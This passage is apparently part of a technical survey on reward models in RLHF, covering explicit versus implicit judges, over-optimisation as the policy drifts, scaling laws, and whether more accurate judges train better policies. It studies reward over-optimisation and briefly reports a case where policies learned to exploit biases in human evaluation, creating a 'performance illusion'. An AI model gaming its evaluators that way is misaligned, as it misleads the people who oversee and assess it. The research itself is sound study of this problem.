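In either case, the judge relied on words rather than meaning, as Razin and colleagues argue. But the size of the effect may depend on accidental overlap between a few phrases. The test used only two paraphrases on each side, and using more prompts or models doesn't make the wording more varied. Repeating the test with paraphrases whose opening words never appeared in training would show whether the reversal remains.

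### Other differences between the judges

Explicit and implicit judges differ in two further ways that could have caused the gap. An implicit judge uses the representations at every position in the response, including positions where the meaning is still unclear, while an explicit judge normally uses only the representation at the last position. An implicit judge also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability.

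Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities in their chat experiment. One variant of the explicit model scored the average of all the response's representations, and one variant of the implicit judge had no reference policy in training or scoring. Both variants behaved much like the originals. The explicit models were more accurate on reworded responses, and the implicit judges were as good or better on maths and code. They tested only one starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, with three training runs per variant. They also caution that early representations might still mislead an implicit judge in tasks where the last token can completely change the response's meaning.

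Subtracting the reference may have reduced accuracy somewhat in the summarisation experiments of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but it can't explain the whole gap, because a policy trained without a reference still judged preferences less accurately than a reward model.

The generative judge that answers "Yes" or "No" uses token probabilities, as an implicit judge does, yet it was as accurate as the explicit model on the Persona paraphrases. This suggests that using probabilities is not in itself the problem. The two judges differ in which tokens they score. A generative judge always scores the same verdict word, so what it learns from one response carries over to any other response with a similar representation. An implicit judge scores the words of the response itself, so what it learns is partly about those words.

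### What neither explanation accounts for

The token explanation only partly fits the chat results, because rewording lowered both judges' accuracy by similar amounts. It better fits the results for the judges trained on maths, where only the implicit judge's accuracy fell to chance on another dataset. However, the two datasets differ in more than wording.

The largest unexplained result is that, after both were trained on chat, the implicit judge ranked maths and code better than the explicit model. If explicit models rely on meaning and implicit judges on particular words, a change of subject might remove the explicit model's advantage, but the theory gives no reason to expect the implicit judge to take the lead. The explicit model may have learned a direction in its representations that reflects good chat, such as a helpful tone, but is irrelevant in mathematics. That would explain why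 the explicit model did badly on RewardBench's maths pairs, but not why the implicit judge did well.

The idea that implicit judges struggle because writing is hard does not explain the results here any better. If it were correct, implicit judges should struggle most on maths and code, which are standard examples of tasks where checking is easier than writing.

Razin and colleagues expect that other factors also affect how the judges generalise. They leave open whether implicit judges are consistently better in some settings.

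## How a judge loses accuracy as the policy changes

Researchers chose the unfamiliar pairs in the matched experiments, but in online training the policy generates them. Training makes the policy generate more of the kinds of responses the judge scores highly, so the judge's mistakes affect which responses it has to rank next.

The judge learns from an early policy's responses, or from a public dataset of other models' responses. The policy then repeatedly generates new responses, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After many updates, the responses no longer resemble the judge's training pairs, so the judge has to extrapolate. Some of its scores will be too low and others too high. Training makes the underrated kinds of response rarer and favors the kinds that the judge overrates most.

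### Why more of the old data may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the rule for labelling them stays the same. People would still label any given pair as they did before, but the policy now produces different pairs.

Write $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ for the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs written by policy $\pi$. Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the parameters that minimise this loss for the starting policy, given unlimited data, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ the parameters that minimise it for the current policy $\pi_i$. By definition,

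$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

If some setting of the judge's parameters reproduced human preferences exactly, it would be the best choice for both policies and the gap would be zero. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no such setting exists, which statisticians call misspecification. A misspecified judge fits common responses well at the expense of rare ones. Unlimited data from the old policy would make the parameter estimates more precise but would not remove this tradeoff.

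As an invented example, suppose that answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, but the judge can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a constant. The starting policy writes 100 to 200 words, so the best constant is positive and the judge ranks every pair correctly. Training against this judge pushes the policy's answers to 400 or 500 words, where longer answers are worse, and the judge now ranks every pair wrongly. Training the judge on a billion more pairs of short answers would leave the constant positive. Because the judge's scores determine the policy's updates, Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited labels and training.

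This argument doesn't apply to a judge that is flexible enough to represent the rise and fall and has unlimited training data. A language model gives every response some probability, so unlimited data would include 500-word answers, and the judge would learn from them that quality falls. A real dataset might contain no such answers, and then even the flexible judge would have to extrapolate to score them. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without misspecification.

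The inequality also doesn't prove that accuracy falls during training. It shows only that, on the new pairs, the old judge is no better than the best one available. It doesn't compare the old judge's performance on new and old pairs, and if the new pairs are easier, the old judge's loss will fall. Ackermann and colleagues claim that a fixed judge's loss must rise as the policy changes. This claim is part of a bound that adds the change in the fixed judge's loss to a similar change for the new judge, but the definitions guarantee only that the sum of the two changes isn't negative.

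### Overrating, misranking and falling quality

Discussions of over-optimisation often run together three separate effects:

- **Overrating:** the judge's average score for the policy's responses rises by more than their true quality does.
- **Loss of pairwise accuracy:** the judge picks the better of two responses from the current policy less often than before.
- **Falling quality:** the policy's responses get worse.

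An invented model with normal distributions shows how these come apart. Each response has a true quality $q$, and the judge gives it the score $s = q + e$, where $e$ is the judge's error. Across the starting policy's responses, $q$ and $e$ are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two random responses, the judge's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_e}\right),$$

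where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. With both equal to 1, accuracy is 75%.

Training the policy optimally against this judge, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, multiplies each response's probability by $e^{s/0.5}$ and rescales, as in the derivation of the implicit reward. For a normal distribution, this shifts the mean without changing the spread. Average quality and average error each rise by 2, so the judge's average score rises by 4, and half of the apparent improvement is overrating. The accuracy is still 75%, however, because a shift that applies to all responses cancels when the judge compares two of them.

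The table adds three variants. Two keep the same averages but change a spread. In the third, training gives every response the same flaw, such as a pompous closing paragraph, which lowers quality by 1 point and adds 5 points of error.

| After training | Change in average score | Change in average quality | Accuracy on new pairs | Accuracy when qualities differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads unchanged | +4 | +2 | 75% | 76% |
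| Spread of quality halved | +4 | +2 | 65% | 76% |
| Spread of error doubled | +4 | +2 | 65% | 64% |
| Every response gains an overrated habit | +4 | −1 | 75% | 76% |

Accuracy falls to 65% both when the judge becomes noisier and when the responses become more alike, so an accuracy curve alone doesn't reveal the cause. Either could explain the decline that Tang and colleagues recorded on their online stream. As the last column shows, comparing accuracy on pairs with the same true difference in quality would separate the two explanations. A golden model that outputs scores makes this comparison possible.

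The habit that the judge overrates is the most troubling case, because quality has fallen while the judge's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses hasn't changed. Once every response contains the habit, comparing current responses with each other can't reveal that the judge overrates it, but comparing them with old responses can. The judge would prefer the new response in 98% of these mixed pairs, although the new response would be better in only 24%, and the judge's accuracy would be 26%.

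### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes with drift, using their golden model. Their main experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and proxies that had each learned from 90,000 labelled pairs. They optimised against each proxy in two ways: by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and by best-of-n selection. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and let $R$ be the gain in golden score over the starting policy. They found that

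$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ is already the KL penalty here.) Roughly, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ is the strength of the later decline.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas empirically, by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (a divergence of about 10). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

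Quality peaks where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

Larger proxies delay the decline. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that one value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as proxies grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The peak depends exponentially on $b$, so small changes in $b$ move it a lot. For example, if $a$ is three times $b$, lowering $b$ by 10% nearly doubles the KL divergence at which quality peaks and raises the peak by about a quarter.

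More preference data also raised golden scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the effect didn't follow as clean a formula. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Training for four passes over the same pairs did not raise the golden score, but training for one pass over four times as many pairs raised it substantially.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its golden score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and golden scores was also nearly the same for both policies. The comparison included only these two sizes, so it could have missed a weak trend.

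*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies a formula for the amount of data. Its authors, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, model training as choosing among responses whose qualities are independent normal variables, given $M$ noisy or noiseless comparisons and a KL budget $K$. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Beyond that budget, the data do not support any benefit from further drift. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests how the best golden score across different amounts of best-of-n selection depends on $M$, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for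 slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy, so the formula still needs to be tested on policies during training.

### Why quality can fall as well as stall

The normal-distribution example follows the law of Gao and colleagues with $b = 0$. At any KL penalty $\beta$, quality rises by $1/\beta$ and the KL divergence is $1/\beta^2$, so the gain is $d$. A perfect judge would produce a gain of $1.41d$. Independent error reduces the gain by the same fraction at every $\beta$, but it never makes the policy worse.

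Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If quality and error are independent and normal, the expected quality of a response with score $s$, measured from the average, is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

which always rises with the score. Since their golden scores rose and then fell, something else must have been going on. They attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution, and give answer length as a possible example: longer answers may be better throughout the training data and stop being better beyond it. This is the mechanism that Ackermann and colleagues later formalised. It remains an interpretation of the curves, because Gao and colleagues tracked average scores and not the proxy's accuracy on pairs from each stage of training.

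Quality doesn't always fall, however. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured overrating and decline separately. They trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies for 600 steps against proxies built on the same two models, with two larger reward models supplying the golden score. Both proxies were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. The share of the proxy's score gain that the golden score did not match was

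$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in golden score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}},$$

with both scores in standard deviations. In the normal-distribution example this share is about 29%, because quality rises by 2 standard deviations and the judge's score by about 2.8. The share was half when measured in points, but the judge's scores are more spread out than true quality.

| Policy | Qwen proxy | Llama proxy |
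|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 41% | 43% |
| Llama | 61% | 66% |

The golden score mostly levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak by the end of training. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The share of the proxy's gain not matched by the golden score rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with stopping the policy before it did much damage. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues, whose main runs had no penalty and who found that adding one worked like stopping early. The direct evidence is thin, though. A run with a looser penalty fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under two tighter penalties, but a drop of 0.067 is within the range of the main runs.

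Declines still occur in newer experiments. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using rewards from a reasoning judge of the same size, the one that had agreed with the golden model on 83.2% of human-written pairs. The policy's golden Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, reached 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the standard Elo scale, the peak policy would beat the final one in about 85% of comparisons.

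The pattern also appears when the judge is a rubric, a list of criteria that a response should meet. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the golden score on prompts unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. In a science experiment, the golden score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Drift in the policy's responses may not be the only cause, since the prompts were unfamiliar.

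People who do the final evaluation may not notice a decline. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a study by Wen and colleagues where RLHF produced a "performance illusion", in which people's impression of the model's performance diverged from its real performance. The paper explains that the policy had learned to exploit biases in human evaluation, which a reward model trained on human labels inherits.

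### Over-optimisation without a separate judge

Policies trained with offline methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though no judge scores their new responses during training and the loop described above can't operate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summarisation task, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each. SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin passes a threshold. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

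Win rates for DPO, IPO and SLiC rose with KL divergence and then fell. With loose KL limits, win rates often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC, and showed little or no decline with the largest model.

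Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues to these results, with the GPT-4 win rate in place of the golden score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they do not show which formula is right. Some of the measured decline could also come from differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the labellers, since GPT-4 did not label the training pairs. Gao and colleagues avoided this complication by using one golden model both to label pairs and to measure the results.

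Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that many policies can fit a finite set of preference pairs equally well. Suppose a dataset contains two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A, and nothing about a third response, C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that writes A and B 50% of the time each as for one that writes them 1% of the time each and C the other 98%.

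In a small simulation, a network was trained on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, while the sequences in the pair became less likely. When the policy is read as a judge, this means it overrates the sequences outside the pair. Because the implicit reward rises with a response's probability, the policy can't overrate a response without also producing it more often. A separate reward model can overrate a response without doing harm until some policy starts producing it.

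Length was one feature on which the policies extrapolated. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a policy's responses predicted their implicit rewards best in the smaller models and under tight KL limits. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features when it has little capacity or a tight KL limit. A penalty on length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, so length can't have been the only feature involved.

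### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Average scores can show that a judge overrates the policy's outputs and that their quality is falling. To show that the judge has become less accurate at comparing pairs, researchers have to test it on pairs from the policy as it changes. Ackermann and colleagues did this in a toy task where the policy chooses points on a plane. The true reward had many peaks and valleys, and the reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was far too small to represent them. Its accuracy on pairs from the current policy started high and quickly fell, while the policy's true reward rose at first and then fell.

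Closer pairs explain at most part of that fall in accuracy. When Ackermann and colleagues retrained the same small network on the original labels, giving more weight to points that the current policy was likely to choose, it became more accurate near that policy. A network of this size could therefore rank those pairs better than it first did. The task shows that covariate shift under misspecification can have the effect the theory describes, but the four-unit network was misspecified by design, and the result doesn't estimate how large the effect is for language models.

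*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) offers indirect evidence from language models. It compares judges trained on responses from the policy itself (Qwen3-1.7B), a weaker Llama 3 model, and the stronger Qwen3-8B. All the judges improved on validation data from their own source. But those trained on another model's responses did not improve results on the downstream task, possibly because they did not generalise to the policy's responses.

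A judge's scores can also stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains Qwen3-1.7B using a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. The problems have answer keys, so the true correctness of all 25,600 answers in a run is known. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true success rate for all 100 training steps, even though the policy's answers kept changing and the judge was not calibrated on them.

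That rules out growing overrating in these runs, but it does not measure pairwise accuracy. A judge that gave every answer the policy's average success rate would have no gap, yet it could not rank any two answers. The runs were also short, and checkable problems may leave less room for error than open-ended writing. In 57% of the groups of eight answers to the same problem, the answers were all right or all wrong, so those groups had no right answer to rank against a wrong one.

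*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) finds that a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves, because every response comes to meet all of its criteria. Even when a rubric generator trained alongside the policy, every response scored at least 0.8 in about 75% of groups. The rubric then no longer separates good responses, though it hasn't started to rank worse responses higher. Responses with equal rubric scores may be equally good, or they may differ in ways that the criteria leave out.

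## Whether a more accurate judge gives a better policy

A judge's accuracy matters to users only if it leads to better responses. The judge can be the policy itself or a separate model. Experiments give little support to the idea that policies write better because they rank responses more accurately. A more accurate separate judge does help train a better policy, but how much it helps depends on which responses it ranks accurately and on how the training method uses its scores.

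### Policies that judge well and policies that write well

For each task, Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's accuracy on the golden-labelled dataset and its win rate against the fixed opponent, using checkpoints from an offline run and an online run. Accuracy and win rate had little correlation among the offline checkpoints. When the online and offline checkpoints are pooled, the correlation looks negative, because the offline policies have higher accuracy but lower win rates. They warn against concluding that accuracy makes a policy write worse, since online training doesn't aim at accuracy on a fixed dataset.

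They infer that raising a policy's accuracy, for example with a different loss or a larger network, is unlikely to improve its writing much. The plot is weak evidence for this because its offline points differ only in how long the policy had trained. Accuracy rises during offline training, but the win rate can rise and then fall through over-optimisation, so the correlation between them can be near zero even if better judging helps early on. The offline policies also vary little in accuracy, and the sampling error in each measurement could hide a modest correlation.

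The online policies' lead at equal KL divergence is more informative, and it generally held on all four tasks. The online policies' best win rates were also higher, by a larger margin on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness. Offline training had the advantage of more tuning. Tang and colleagues pooled its results over several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, but used one fixed configuration for online training.

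The online policies did better than the offline policies despite learning from the proxy model's labels, which contained mistakes. The offline policies learned directly from the golden model's labels, so more accurate labels can't explain the difference. The online policies probably did better because their labels applied to responses they were writing at the time.

### The same responses in a different order

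Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because the policy sees a wider variety of responses. They trained a policy offline on the same prompts, responses and labels that the online policy saw, but in random order. On most tasks, it did little better than a policy trained offline on the original dataset.

Performance fell only when the shuffling was heavy, so the responses don't have to come from the current policy, as long as they come from one close to it.

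Two more datasets, both labelled by the golden model, support this. The first paired responses from the starting policy with responses from an online policy after 800 steps. The second paired responses from step 800 with responses from step 4,000. Offline training worked about as well on the first dataset as on the original one, and better than on the second. The second worked no better than pairs in which both responses came from step 4,000, although its pairs should have differed more in quality. Accurate labels and a clear difference in quality were not enough when both responses were unlike what the policy was writing.

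On Chat Arena, one of three exceptions to the general result about shuffled data, offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training. Producing the shuffled dataset requires a complete online run, so training on it offline isn't a practical shortcut.

Another exception is the Best-of-2 loss, which raises the probability of the winner and ignores the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bo2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

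Tang and colleagues tried this loss on three tasks. Online training still beat offline training on two of them, while on Chat Arena offline training did as well or slightly better. But offline training on the shuffled pairs roughly matched online training, so the variety of responses explains much more of the gap under this loss than under IPO. This may be because imitating a good response moves the policy towards it at any stage of training, whereas widening the margin between two responses that the policy almost never writes might not make the better one more likely.

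The third exception is the larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, which were trained with the same proxy. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and offline training on shuffled data shrank considerably as the policy grew. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly and may stop shrinking at some size. These trends are based on three model sizes, and the larger models were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

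### Gaining accuracy while preferred responses become less likely

A policy can become a better judge without becoming more likely to write the responses that it correctly prefers. The IPO and DPO losses depend only on the margin between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's, so lowering both probabilities works as well as raising the winner's, provided the loser's falls further. These two invented policies have the same margin on a pair:

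| | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Margin | Winner's probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | +1 | −4 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Policy 2 | −4 | −9 | 5 | 0.018 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, both policies hit the IPO target exactly, and both rank the pair correctly. Policy 2 is about 55 times less likely to write the winner than it was before training. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on how good those responses are.

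Tang and colleagues saw the winners' average log-ratio fall in every type of run, which fits the second pattern. The fall was largest in offline training, the only type that taught policies to rank the dataset. They conclude that offline training improves a policy's writing much less directly than online training, which moves probability towards the better responses among those the policy already writes. They caution that the size of the fall depends on the dataset and that other researchers have seen milder cases.

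Falling probabilities are not in themselves a sign of bad writing, since the online policies showed them too. Some fall is close to unavoidable. The starting policy had trained on both responses in each pair, so the dataset's responses resemble samples from the reference policy. If they were exactly that, their average log-ratio would be $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Half of the responses are winners and half are losers, so the winners' average log-ratio would be

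$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{\rho} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average margin. (This KL divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, unlike the one that measures drift elsewhere in these experiments.) The winners become less probable as soon as this divergence exceeds half the average margin. For an online policy that ranks the dataset no better than chance, the average margin is probably small, so almost any change to the policy lowers the winners' probability, including a change for the better.

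### Explicit and implicit judges as teachers

The quality of a separate judge can affect the policy more directly, because the judge labels the pairs the policy trains on. Lin and colleagues used iterative DPO to compare explicit and implicit reward models in this role. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, both starting from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. The DPO policy then trained for two more rounds on a new set of prompts. In one version the explicit model labelled the policy's responses, and in the other the policy's own implicit reward did.

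They measured the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. The figures are win rates with a correction for the advantage of longer responses:

| Judge | Before DPO | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit judge and 1.0 with the implicit one, nearly all of it in the first round. The explicit judge was also more accurate with this base model and dataset. This fits the view that a more accurate judge trains a better policy, but it is a single comparison with one small model, and Lin and colleagues give no margins of error for the win rates. The judges also differ in more than accuracy. An implicit judge has learned from the same updates as the policy it trains, so it may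 repeat the policy's mistakes, some of which an independently trained judge would correct.

A result in the paper that introduced DPO seems to count against the idea that a more accurate judge gives a better policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO against a separate reward model, both to summarise Reddit posts, then had both summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-4 rated the DPO policy's summaries higher, although Lin and colleagues later found that explicit reward models judge responses to unfamiliar prompts more accurately than DPO policies do.

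The two findings are compatible. No judge scored news summaries while Rafailov and colleagues were training their policies, so their test measured how well finished policies handle new prompts and did not measure how well judges handle them. Their policies also differed both in training algorithm and in whether they had a separate judge, while Lin and colleagues used DPO in both versions and changed only the judge.

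### Moderately accurate judges that trained better policies

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that the most accurate judges did not train the best policies. They used PPO to train T5 policies of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. By training the reward models for different numbers of steps, Chen, Zhu and colleagues obtained judges with a range of accuracies:

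| Quality judged | Accuracy of the judges used in training | Accuracy of the evaluating model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Each judge's accuracy is its classification accuracy on held-out data. For all three qualities, training with moderately accurate judges produced the best policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate judges led to overfitting, but they leave direct tests of the judges' generalisation to future work.

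The table shows that the models used to pick the best policy were barely more accurate than the best judges under test, and all three were wrong on more than a fifth of cases. The experiment therefore can't establish that people would have preferred the policies trained by the less accurate judges. Still, weak evaluators don't fully explain the result, because if they resembled any of the judges, it was probably the most accurate ones, and that should have helped the policies those judges trained.

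Selection may explain more of the peak at moderate accuracy. If all ten judges produced equally good policies on average and the results differed only by chance, the most accurate judge would produce the best policy one time in ten. Repeated training runs for each judge would show whether the peak is real.

The less accurate judges had also trained for fewer steps, so their scores may have differed in size and spread as well as in accuracy. With the smallest policy, the judges that produced the best policies for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate judges, but the one that produced the best policy for factuality gave less variable rewards. A link between more variable scores and better policies would therefore fit two of the three cases.

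### Accurate rankings with nearly equal scores

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but many reinforcement learning methods also use how much higher it scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* studies policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of those below it. If all the responses a policy is likely to write have almost the same score, each update is tiny, even if the judge ranks them perfectly.

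Suppose a policy writes three responses with equal probability. One judge ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. The other has widely spaced scores but puts B and C in the wrong order:

| | True quality | Accurate judge | Less accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Response C | −1 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Average quality after one step | | 0.002 | 0.127 |

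In the simplest policy gradient method, the policy stores one number $\theta_y$ for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. One step changes each number by

$$\Delta\theta_y = \eta\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\eta$ is the learning rate, set to 1 here. Average quality starts at 0. The less accurate judge improves it almost 60 times as much in one step, because it gives the best response a much higher score than the others.

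In this example, multiplying the accurate judge's scores by 100 would let the policy learn more from them than from the other judge's scores. Rescaling helps much less if scores must stay between −1 and 1 and the accurate judge also gives −1 to a nonsensical response. Its scores then already cover about half of the allowed range, so rescaling can at most double the gaps between A, B and C. Most of the range separates the nonsensical response from everything else, and the policy learns little from that because it almost never writes that response.

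The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the judge's scores over responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

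A second theorem concerns simple policies like the one in the example, which store a separate number for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate judge that makes it fast. The inaccurate judge gives one good response a much higher score than all the others and can rank the rest backwards. With 1,000 possible responses, it can be right on as few as 0.2% of pairs. At almost any level of accuracy, some judges make training fast and others make it slow, so this extreme construction doesn't mean that accuracy makes a judge worse for training.

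The experiments behind the paper used a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the golden model. Five judges learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, all with golden labels. A sixth had the golden model's exact rankings but much smaller gaps between scores. All the judges' scores were on a common scale:

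| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Golden rankings, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Golden model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate judge with small gaps improved the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate judges did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward more than training directly on the golden model's scores. Across the six judges, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance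 and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence about ordinary judges than they seem. The sixth judge was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, and with only six points, one can dominate the correlation. The five trained judges rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. They do suggest that accuracy on another model's responses is a poor guide to how well a judge trains a policy. The judge trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on another model's responses but the least accurate on the policy's own, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that training with judges of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

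Reward variance affects the speed of training, but a fast start can lead to a worse result. With longer training against a proxy, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes declined. Policies trained with more accurate judges also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. Comparing policies at equal KL, as in the comparison of online and offline training, would therefore favour accurate judges more than comparing them after equal numbers of steps.

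A second set of experiments, with public reward models, showed that high variance can't replace accuracy. One judge had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gain in its own scores. But the judge was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise as much. Which of the four judges worked best also depended on the policy, since a judge may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but nearly identical scores to another's.

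None of this applies directly when the judge only picks a winner. The online IPO runs of Tang and colleagues and the iterative DPO of Lin and colleagues use only the order of the scores, so the size of the gap between them has no effect. Best-of-n selection also uses only the order, and a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for it.

### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a public benchmark, because training a policy with each candidate is expensive. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this practice by training policies with nine well-known reward models and asking people to compare the results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the winner, and a response from a randomly chosen position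 in the ranking became the loser. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between these nine copies and three unmodified Llama models.

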